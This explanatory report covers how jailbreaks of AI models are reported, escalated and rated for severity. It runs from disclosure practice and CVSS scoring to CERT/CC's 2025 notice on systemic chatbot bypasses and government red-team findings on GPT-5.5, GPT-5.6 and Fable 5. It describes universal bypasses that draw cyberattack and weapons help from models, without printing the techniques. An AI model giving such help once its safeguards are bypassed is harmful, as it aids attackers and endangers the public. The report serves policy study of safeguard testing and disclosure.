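# How outside findings of AI safeguard bypasses are reported, escalated and rated for severity

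## What a safeguard bypass is and who hears about it

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. Developers of the most capable models try to block help with, for example, chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks, but people outside these companies keep finding ways around the safeguards. Someone then has to tell the developer, judge how dangerous the finding is, and decide whether rival companies, governments and the public should hear of it. The software security field developed customs for this over several decades, while AI companies and governments have only begun to do so. In June 2026, the US government's reaction to one reported bypass took Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

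### The layers of protection

A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, usually has several safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for Fable 5. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they flag as dangerous. Offline monitoring checks past use for patterns of misuse, which can lead to an account ban. Access controls determine who may use the model.

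The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sorts safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Access safeguards keep a dangerous person away from the system, system safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful help, and maintenance safeguards keep the protections working as new bypasses appear. Most outside reports concern system safeguards. The finder has an ordinary account and gets an answer that the system should have withheld.

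Knowing that a bypass exists is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. Chatbots commonly run on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to keep those instructions private, and a user gets the chatbot to print them anyway. The user has got past a restriction but obtained only a page of notes on tone and formatting. Anthropic does not try to prevent this with Claude, since it publishes the system prompts itself.

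### Breadth and capability gain

Harm is especially hard to judge where a capability is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a company's security staff and someone planning to break in may both want a model to search the company's code for flaws. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a further band of probably innocent requests that it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the June events, grades bypasses by how far past that margin they reach. A minor bypass gets the user into the margin and little further. A narrow harmful bypass unblocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unblocks a whole class of them. The grading is sensible, but it depends on a boundary that the developer set and can change.

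Other bodies define "universal" differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a bypass as universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. One early ChatGPT bypass worked for cyberattacks, weapons and prohibited sexual content. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, instead requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. Only FAR.AI's definition sets a numerical threshold, so two people can agree on every test result for a technique and still disagree about whether it is universal.

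The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a universal bypass for every system the institute had tested. The answers obtained through these bypasses were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Unlike breadth, capability gain, or uplift, measures what a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. It therefore depends on those tools as much as on the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. If a bypass had led a model to Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the gain would have been large. A bypassed model that finds Log4Shell today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it. The gain also shrinks if an attacker needs expert knowledge to pick the working answers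 out of many bad ones.

Researchers can measure uplift by experiment. When the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, the odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That figure measures uplift from the models themselves. Measuring uplift from a bypass would require comparing the bypassed model with the best tool an attacker could otherwise get, and few finders can run such a trial.

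### Five kinds of finder

What a finder can establish, and whom it can tell, depends largely on how it came to be testing the model.

Contracted testers work with the developer, often before release, and tend to see the most of any outsiders. According to OpenAI (2026), some outside cyber evaluations use models with lowered safeguards to measure their underlying capability. OpenAI has acknowledged that confidentiality and publication terms bind these testers. They can reach the developer's safety staff directly, but this gives them limited influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, draw on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers. They write that labs listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to fix problems, and do not guarantee that they will act.

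Government institutes, such as the UK's and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test in cooperation with developers and can report findings directly to officials. The UK institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, which gives it a basis for comparison that a single company lacks. Because it has a duty of caution, its trends report withholds the details of high-risk tests and does not rank named models.

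A business partner uses or resells the model under a commercial contract. It has contacts at the developer, and a large partner also has contacts in government. A report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude, led to the Fable 5 suspension.

Bounty hunters are outsiders who find flaws through programmes that pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for bypasses that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A hunter must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before submitting a finding to the developer, which grades it by criteria the hunter cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these NDAs have no end date and leave unclear whether a hunter may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

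Independent researchers have agreed only to the terms of use, which forbid probing for harmful answers. They know only what any user can observe. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research through the implied threat of a ban. Researchers can also have trouble finding where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know about the existing ones. Some post their findings on social media, where attackers can read them too. Since the suspension, Anthropic has accepted reports of cyber bypasses of Fable 5 from anyone, without an NDA.

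### The escalation path

In principle, the finder reports a bypass to the developer, which reproduces it, rates it and works on a fix. The finding then goes to other developers whose models share the weakness, to government, and to the public once publication no longer helps attackers much. In practice, many reports stop at the developer. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI companies pass reports to competitors, so a finder who wants every affected company to know must write to each of them. The reporting forms in their survey had between 7 and 53 fields.

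The main exception is a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and lists jailbreaks among the things they may share. Members have since exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not one of the six. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify the appropriate US officials when it learns of a significant bypass. These steps don't have to happen in order. A partner can go to officials while the developer is still assessing the report, and a frustrated researcher can go straight to the public.

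Software security addresses that last risk through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time for repair, called the embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and that finders could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime. A permanent NDA also keeps a dangerous technique away from attackers, but without a publication date, the maker has less pressure to finish the repair.

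Reporting fails if finders are afraid to come forward. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges for conventional security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* argues for an AI equivalent, citing an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed in March 2024. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms, has since published a standard version. An organisation that adopts it promises to take no legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party sues. Under HackerOne's rules for security research, researchers who act in bad faith,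 for example through extortion, lose protection. The AI promise covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so a researcher who wants to test one technique on several companies' models needs a promise from each company.

### Severity, priority and the word "incident"

A developer that receives many reports has to triage them, which means sorting them by severity and priority. Severity is how much harm a finding could lead to, and priority also takes into account how likely and how urgent that harm is. A government laboratory might hold, in confidence, a technique that draws real weapons advice from a model while a much weaker technique is spreading on social media. The laboratory's technique is more severe, but the weaker one may need the engineers' attention sooner. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need to know whether a finder has published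 or is about to. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only those of Google and CERT/CC, a long-standing US centre for coordinating software flaw reports, include this question.

A flaw report describes a possible problem, unlike an incident report, which records one that has happened. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A bypass that a tester finds is a flaw, and a criminal who uses it causes an incident. The two can overlap, though, because a tester who extracts forbidden text from a public model has arguably produced a policy violation.

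The choice of word matters because legal duties to report generally apply to incidents. The Frontier Model Forum wants the sharing of near misses and other early warnings to stay voluntary, arguing that broad reporting duties would bury the serious signals. That concern is reasonable, but it comes from the companies that would have to file the reports. Under the Forum's approach, reporting most bypasses that outsiders find would be voluntary.

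### Why the software model fits badly

A bypass is hard to treat like an ordinary software flaw, with a patch and a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity scale. A software flaw is usually either present or absent in a given version, but a bypass works only some of the time. The same text can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, which is why Timm and colleagues count success rates. So a developer that tries a reported technique twice and sees two refusals has not disproved the report.

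Repairs also vary in how complete they are. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant. Its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more innocent coding requests. CNAS attributes the difficulty to the way a model learns the boundary between answering and refusing, which it does from examples and never perfectly. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's two-week repair supports them for a single known technique, but it is weaker evidence about variants that nobody has reported yet. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers cannot patch the weakness at all in open-weight models, which anyone can download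 and run.

A bypass can also work on rival products. CERT/CC has described one that worked on eight companies' chatbots. But the cost of breaking frontier models varied more than a hundredfold in tests by Timm and colleagues, so one technique may deserve different severity ratings at different firms. The researchers shared unredacted transcripts privately with the affected developers.

Ratings also go out of date, because a technique that is a nuisance on a weak model can be dangerous on a more capable one. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so the next model may be more useful to an attacker without being harder to bypass.

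All this complicates the embargo, which assumes that the repair will be finished at some point. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (2026)*, from an industry benchmarking consortium, recommends weighing severity, transferability, scalability and patchability before releasing details. Developers often hold the best evidence for that assessment, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to play a finding down. An outsider whose reputation depends on the discovery may have reason to exaggerate it. In any particular case, it therefore matters a great deal who rated the finding, what evidence they used, and what happened afterward.

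## Software vulnerability scores and the CERT/CC notice on chatbot bypasses

CVSS is the usual severity rating for ordinary software flaws. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, Anthropic modeled its severity scale for bypasses, announced in June 2026, on CVSS. CVSS itself can also be used to score a bypass, but the score has little to do with what people fear about bypasses.

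### From answers to a number

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS). Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10.

Four of the questions concern how easily someone can attack:

- Attack vector (AV): can the attacker work across the internet, or only from nearby or by touching the device?
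- Attack complexity (AC): does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control?
- Privileges required (PR): does the attacker need an account, and how powerful a one?
- User interaction (UI): does somebody else have to do something first, such as open a file?

Three more concern damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each of which the analyst rates as None, Low or High. The last question is scope (S), which asks whether the damage reaches a component that a different security authority controls. If it does not, scope is "unchanged" and the formula is:

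Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to the next tenth and capped at 10

Each answer stands for a constant. For instance, an attack across a network counts as 0.85, and one that requires touching the device counts as 0.2. For each of the three kinds of damage, High is 0.56, Low is 0.22 and None is 0. If Impact is zero, the base score is zero. FIRST also sorts the scores into bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9, and Critical above that.

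In one example, an attacker bypasses the safeguards of a chatbot hosted on its maker's servers. The attacker works over the network (0.85) with a technique that succeeds reliably (0.77), has an ordinary user account (0.62), and needs nobody else's help (0.85). The bypass exposes no private data and does not slow the service, so confidentiality and availability are both rated None.

Integrity is harder to rate. FIRST defines it as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and most of its examples involve someone altering files. A chatbot that gives answers its maker meant to withhold has arguably lost a little integrity, so an analyst might choose Low. The resulting rating, in standard shorthand, is AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84, and impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The sum, 4.25, rounds up to 4.3, which is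 a Medium score.

Another analyst could defend High, because FIRST's definition of High integrity damage includes "a complete loss of protection". Impact then rises to 3.60 and the score to 6.5. Other readings are possible as well:

| Reading of the bypass | Change from the first vector | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers have lost some integrity | None | 4.3 | Medium |
| The protection has failed completely | I:H | 6.5 | Medium |
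| The chatbot works without an account | PR:N | 5.3 | Medium |
| The attacker cannot succeed at will | AC:H | 3.1 | Low |
| The attacker has altered no data at all | I:N | 0.0 | None |
| The chatbot only prints its hidden system prompt | C:L and I:N | 4.3 | Medium |

Attack complexity is hard to rate because most bypasses work only some of the time. FIRST reserves High complexity for attacks that take measurable effort before the attacker can expect success. A technique that fails twice and then works may have taken the attacker half a minute. Analysts could reasonably differ over whether that counts as measurable effort, and choosing High lowers the bypass's severity rating from Medium to Low.

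### The same score for an insult and a weapon

None of the eight questions asks what the model writes once the safeguard has failed. A bypass that produces an insult and one that produces working weapon instructions both score 4.3, or 6.5 if the analyst picks High for integrity.

This is because CVSS measures harm to the system under attack. FIRST allows the damaged component to be a software application, a hardware device or a network resource. A person later injured with the weapon is none of these. Marking scope as changed, to record that the harm falls outside the chatbot, raises the first vector's score only to 5.0, and does the same for the insult.

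FIRST lists "life or property threatened" among the factors outside CVSS, along with the number of customers, the money lost in a breach and public sentiment, and leaves organisations to weigh these for themselves. This works tolerably well for software. A hospital's security team, for example, knows what its own server does and can judge what losing it would mean. But after a bypass, the chatbot keeps working as before and nearly all the possible harm falls on strangers, so a score that excludes this harm leaves out most of the severity.

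The formula closely reproduces the expert opinions used to build it. A special interest group at FIRST, with members from Microsoft, Oracle, Intel, CERT/CC and others, sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to fit the formula to those bands. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, compared the resulting scores with the nearest scoring systems that completely match the recorded expert opinion. The mean distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. However, the experts were judging software flaws, so the exercise did not test how they would rank two chatbot answers.

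Rating whole categories of attack does not solve the problem either. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 references on the security of language model systems, selected from 2,217, and gives each threat it identifies a severity level. It sorts the threats under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same three kinds of damage that CVSS counts. Such a ranking can help a company decide which defences to build first, but it is much less useful for comparing two jailbreak reports, because findings of the same type get the same level however different the answers they unlock.

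Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, partly accounts for harm to people. According to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, FIRST dropped the scope question and now has analysts rate damage to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent" systems separately. FIRST also added safety metrics in two places.

One is a supplemental metric called Safety, which CERT/CC's *Safety* defines as the potential for harm to humans or the environment. An analyst marks it Present if the consequences are at least "marginal" under IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Weapon instructions might well qualify. However, supplemental metrics do not change the final score under version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification.

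Safety also appears among the environmental metrics, which an organisation uses to adjust a score to its own circumstances, and here its value can change the score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* ties it to a person who "can be predictably injured" when someone exploits the flaw. According to SecurityWeek, FIRST presented the addition as a way to cover industrial equipment and connected devices. Exploiting a flaw in a pump controller can injure the worker beside the pump without anyone making a further decision. A chatbot's answer leads to an injury only if another person obtains materials, follows the instructions and succeeds, so analysts would probably argue about whether anyone is "predictably" injured.

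In any case, few readers would see the result. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs and many organisations consult for scores, covers only base metrics, not threat, environmental or supplemental ones.

### Who assigns scores, and how far they agree

FIRST expects most base scores to come from the organisation that maintains the product, or from someone scoring on its behalf. In practice, a body called a CVE Numbering Authority, often the vendor or a security company, enters the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and may attach a score. Until April 2026, NIST's analysts added their own score, even when the authority had already given one.

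NIST has largely stopped providing that second opinion. Submissions to the catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear their backlog. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added details only to entries that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely scores a flaw that the numbering authority has already scored (NIST, 2026). Anyone can request a separate score by email, but if nobody does, the only score may be a vendor's rating of its own product.

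The second opinion could change a flaw's severity rating. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026* (2026) compares NIST analysts' answers for 40 flaws with those of Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites. The two sides agreed on 264 of 320 answers (82.5%) and disagreed on 56, more than one per flaw on average. Even a single answer can affect the score considerably. For CVE-2019-25212, Wordfence recorded serious damage to confidentiality only, while NIST also recorded serious damage to integrity and availability. The formula gives 4.9 (Medium) for Wordfence's answers and 7.2 (High) for NIST's.

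Agreement was higher with HiddenLayer, an AI security firm. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) reports a figure of 92.6%. In one case where they differed, HiddenLayer thought the attacker needed basic privileges and the NVD analyst thought none were needed. In the chatbot example, the answer to the same question determines whether the score is 4.3 or 5.3.

Individual scorers are also inconsistent over time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who answered some questions inconsistently even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59 participants rated flaws from the main study again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave a different severity rating. Training everyone at one organisation in the same way would therefore remove only part of the inconsistency.

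Companies that receive thousands of reports would like language models to score them. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well models do this on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine learning software. The vendor and the finder had already agreed on the CVSS answers for each report, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with those. They tested eight models, none newer than early 2025, with several prompt styles.

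The best combination put 49.58% of reports in the right severity band, compared with 39.17% for answering "Medium" every time. Extra training on other reports raised one small model to 56.25%, which Feng and colleagues call an optimistic upper bound because they chose its settings using the test reports. The models tended strongly to overrate severity, and between 45.4% and 91.0% of scores were too high, depending on the model and prompt. No model that had seen a worked example recognised more than one of the 25 reports in the Low band.

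Feng and colleagues have a persuasive explanation for why scores skew high. A rater needs only one plausible route to disaster to justify a high score, but must be confident that no such route exists to justify a low one, and a report rarely contains enough information for that. When a report is incomplete, the models tend to score it for the worst case. Finders also have a reason to emphasize what a flaw could lead to, since bounties usually grow with severity.

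One report in their study concerned a missing password check when someone changes an account's email address. The published Huntr score was 8.1, which reflects a full account takeover that the finder had never claimed. NVD gave the same flaw 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a far newer model, also inferred a takeover and scored the report at 6.1. Its score fell to 4.2 after the researchers reorganised the report to separate what the finder had observed from what they said might follow. The researchers examined only four reports in this way, and the two published scores differed on three of them.

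The accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. But accuracy did not rise with capability among the eight models that Feng and colleagues tested, and a model with better arithmetic still lacks any facts that a report omits. Severity is even easier to overstate in reports of bypasses. A transcript in which a model begins to answer a question about a pathogen shows that a restriction failed, but it usually doesn't show whether the answer was correct or whether a reader could act on it.

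### Probability and action instead of a score

A severity score does not measure how likely attackers are to use a flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also manages, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a statistical model with 16 inputs. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS now uses more than 1,400 inputs, including data from companies that monitor internet traffic for attacks. Resilient Cyber also says that organisations using version 3 could cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy.

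An equivalent of EPSS for chatbot bypasses would be hard to build. EPSS covers flaws that have public catalogue entries, and many independent observers can see attackers trying to exploit them. A bypass of a hosted chatbot rarely has an entry, and the evidence of its use is mostly in the developer's own logs. An outside body could estimate the probability that a bypass will be used only if developers shared that evidence, so it would depend on the party with the most to gain from a low estimate.

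Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at CERT/CC developed, uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. An analyst works through the tree, and the answers lead to an action. Different stakeholders use different trees, since the maker of a product and a hospital that runs it have different decisions to make.

The US government has recently put a version of this into force. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, issued a directive that sets federal agencies' patching deadlines by risk. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, an analysis by a security vendor, sets out the four questions:

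- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

An agency has three days to repair a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Less urgent flaws must be repaired within 14 days, within 60 days or in the next system upgrade. Agencies have to meet these deadlines from about 7 December 2026. A weakness of the approach is that it depends on honest answers to the questions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the AI security firm Suzu Labs asked who, after deep cuts at CISA, would make sure that agencies carry out real assessments.

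Three of the four questions apply fairly well to bypasses. The public can reach a hosted chatbot, a script can often send the prompts, and a developer may be able to find signs of misuse in its logs. The question about control has the same problem as CVSS, because the attacker gains control only of the model's answers. A tree for bypasses would need questions about what those answers make possible and what the model can reach. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems.

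### The notice of April 2025

CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, helps when a flaw affects more vendors than its finder can easily handle alone. Its staff contact the vendors, collect their replies and publish a vulnerability note that lists the affected vendors. In spring 2025 they did this for two chatbot bypasses, with CISA as sponsor. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, credits one bypass to David Kuzsmar and the other to Jacob Liddle.

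Kuzsmar's bypass worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Liddle's worked on all of them except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every service, so CERT/CC described the weakness as systemic.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April. The first five companies therefore had 50 days, slightly more than CERT/CC's default of 45, while Meta had 38 and X only 17. Copilot is among the affected services, but the list of vendor responses has no entry for Microsoft.

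Only DeepSeek has a published reply, dated 27 March. Kuzsmar's example apparently included what looked like the chatbot's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked, and that it considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability. The notice's entry for DeepSeek accordingly reads "not affected" for Kuzsmar's bypass, but its main text lists DeepSeek among the services the bypass affects.

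The two entries conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek denied that anyone had obtained confidential data but did not deny that the bypass worked. In CVSS terms, that is a dispute over one answer. The first chatbot vector would score 5.4 with a genuine leak of limited information and 4.3 without one. Still, an engineer who read only the vendor entry would conclude that DeepSeek's chatbot had resisted the technique.

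CERT/CC called the bypasses "of low severity on their own" but gave no score or reasons. It may have been thinking in CVSS terms. The bypasses left the vendors' services running and, if DeepSeek was right, exposed no private data, so the arithmetic above would give a modest starting score. A score in the Low band would require a further judgement, such as that the attacker cannot succeed at will. Another possible reason is that CERT/CC thought the chatbots of early 2025 gave criminals little they could not find elsewhere.

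CERT/CC rated the bypasses as low severity only "on their own". It went on to warn that a motivated attacker could obtain material on drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware, that the spread across so many services raised the risk, and that using a legitimate service could hide the attacker's activity. The CVSS base formula does not account for the subject of an answer or the number of vendors affected, so CERT/CC could describe both only in prose, beside a low severity label.

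CERT/CC also gave eight companies a single label, which is coarse, and published no success rates to show whether the bypasses worked equally well against all of them. It did not test how useful the answers were either. Such a test would have helped readers judge whether "low severity" or the warning that followed it was more accurate.

The arrangement helped the finders because they could report to one place and CERT/CC approached the competing companies for them. Getting answers was harder. CERT/CC can ask a vendor for a statement, but nothing in the notice indicates that it can compel one. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but did not name them. When it last revised the notice, on 29 April 2025, the entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X all still read "unknown".

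## Government testers: the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the GAO

CERT/CC contacted the chatbot makers as an outsider, and its notice does not show which of them fixed anything. The UK AI Security Institute works more closely with developers, who give it models to test, often before release. Its researchers report bypasses directly to the people who can fix them. In 2026 it found universal bypasses in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI worked on fixes with little public attention. By contrast, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four AI platforms that spring without telling the companies and reported the results to a senator.

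### What the institutes see and whom they tell

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the UK institute could see. OpenAI monitors conversations in two layers. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second AI model, the safety reasoner, decides whether to block the answer. Unlike someone attacking the model through an ordinary account, the institute could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

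The institute reports each bypass to OpenAI, OpenAI changes the system, and the institute attacks it again. In its accounts of the testing, OpenAI does not mention any briefing of officials, any duty to repair what the institute finds, or any duty to hold back a release until the institute is satisfied. It released GPT-5.5 before the institute had confirmed the repair, and GPT-5.6 when the institute expected to find more bypasses, though it says it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards". The institute's influence seems to rest on persuasion and on the developer's wish to be able to say something reassuring in the system card.

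The public learns of a finding mainly from the system card, where the developer usually describes it in a single paragraph. The institute also publishes its own evaluations. In February 2026 it published research on a general attack method that CNAS describes as the strongest yet against closed models. Such research helps other developers test their defences, but it is also available to attackers.

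Less is public about arrangements in the United States. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the Commerce Department announced on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) would hand over new models before deployment for CAISI to test for security vulnerabilities. By 11 May the details had gone from the department's website, and the old link later led to CAISI's site. The removal made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had agreed to, though it does not mean that the testing stopped. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a section on safeguard testing by the UK institute but no such section for CAISI, so most of the public evidence on how this route works comes from the UK.

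### ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and time as a measure

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK institute, Davies names two cases from 2025, ChatGPT Agent (a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user) and GPT-5. The team found a number of attacks, reported them to OpenAI and worked with the company on fixes. Davies gives no time or severity rating for either model, and does not say whether his team retested the final fixes.

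Davies says his team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he defines as methods that someone can use repeatedly to get accurate, harmful help with a process that takes many exchanges. The team has little interest in a single toxic answer. It measures a safeguard by how long it takes to defeat, which Davies calls a rough metric. The team defeated one model's safeguards in about 10 minutes, while those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

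Part of the 40-fold gap arose because the team used a public attack it already knew on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second. The time needed also depends heavily on the type of misuse. Davies says that one model took around five hours to unlock for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, because the developer had focused its effort on biology. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

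A long search shows that a bypass was hard for a skilled attacker to find, but not how much harm it could do or how easily others could repeat it once they had a copy.

### GPT-5.5

In April 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards using a set of malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. After six hours of expert work, the institute had a universal bypass that got forbidden content for every request in the set, OpenAI reported in the model's system card on 23 April. The bypass also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a long task in many steps.

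OpenAI's account of the bypass contains no severity rating. The company did rate the model's cybersecurity capability, as "High", which is below its top level, "Critical". To reach Critical, a model would have to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The rating measures what the model can do without its safeguards, so it sets an upper limit on the harm from a complete bypass, but it would be the same whether a bypass unlocked everything or a single answer.

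OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the report. The institute could not check the updated safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a press account of the institute's evaluation, reports the same. OpenAI released the model without outside confirmation that the repair worked.

OpenAI did have some evidence from other outside testers, who had found serious cyber bypasses in separate campaigns. It reports that the launch version blocked all the high-severity ones it had verified. That is reassuring about those bypasses, but it does not show that the launch version blocked the institute's bypass or a close variant of it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI alone decided that the repair of the weakness the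 institute had found was good enough.

### Fable 5

The same institute tested Fable 5. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model card that the institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

For cyberattacks, the extension to agent tasks is the more worrying part. OpenAI reasons about its own models that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a fresh bypass for each turn gets worse results while using rapidly increasing resources. An attacker whose bypass holds for the whole task avoids both problems. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal bypasses and worries less about those that work for one task.

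CNAS does not say which requests the Fable 5 bypass unlocked, how Anthropic rated it, or whether Anthropic fixed it before release and had the fix retested. Without these details, nobody can properly compare the institute's finding with the Amazon report that followed within days of the launch.

The speed was still a setback for Anthropic, which in January 2026 had reported no universal bypass of its defences after more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. CNAS attributes the change to the institute's February research, which it says made bypasses easier to find. That is plausible, though the January and Fable 5 tests may have covered different safeguards and requests.

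### GPT-5.6

OpenAI published its card for the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, after the Fable 5 suspension. The institute had tested the safeguards over several rounds and found universal cyber bypasses in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks that involved finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Some bypasses make a model's answers worse, but these appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill.

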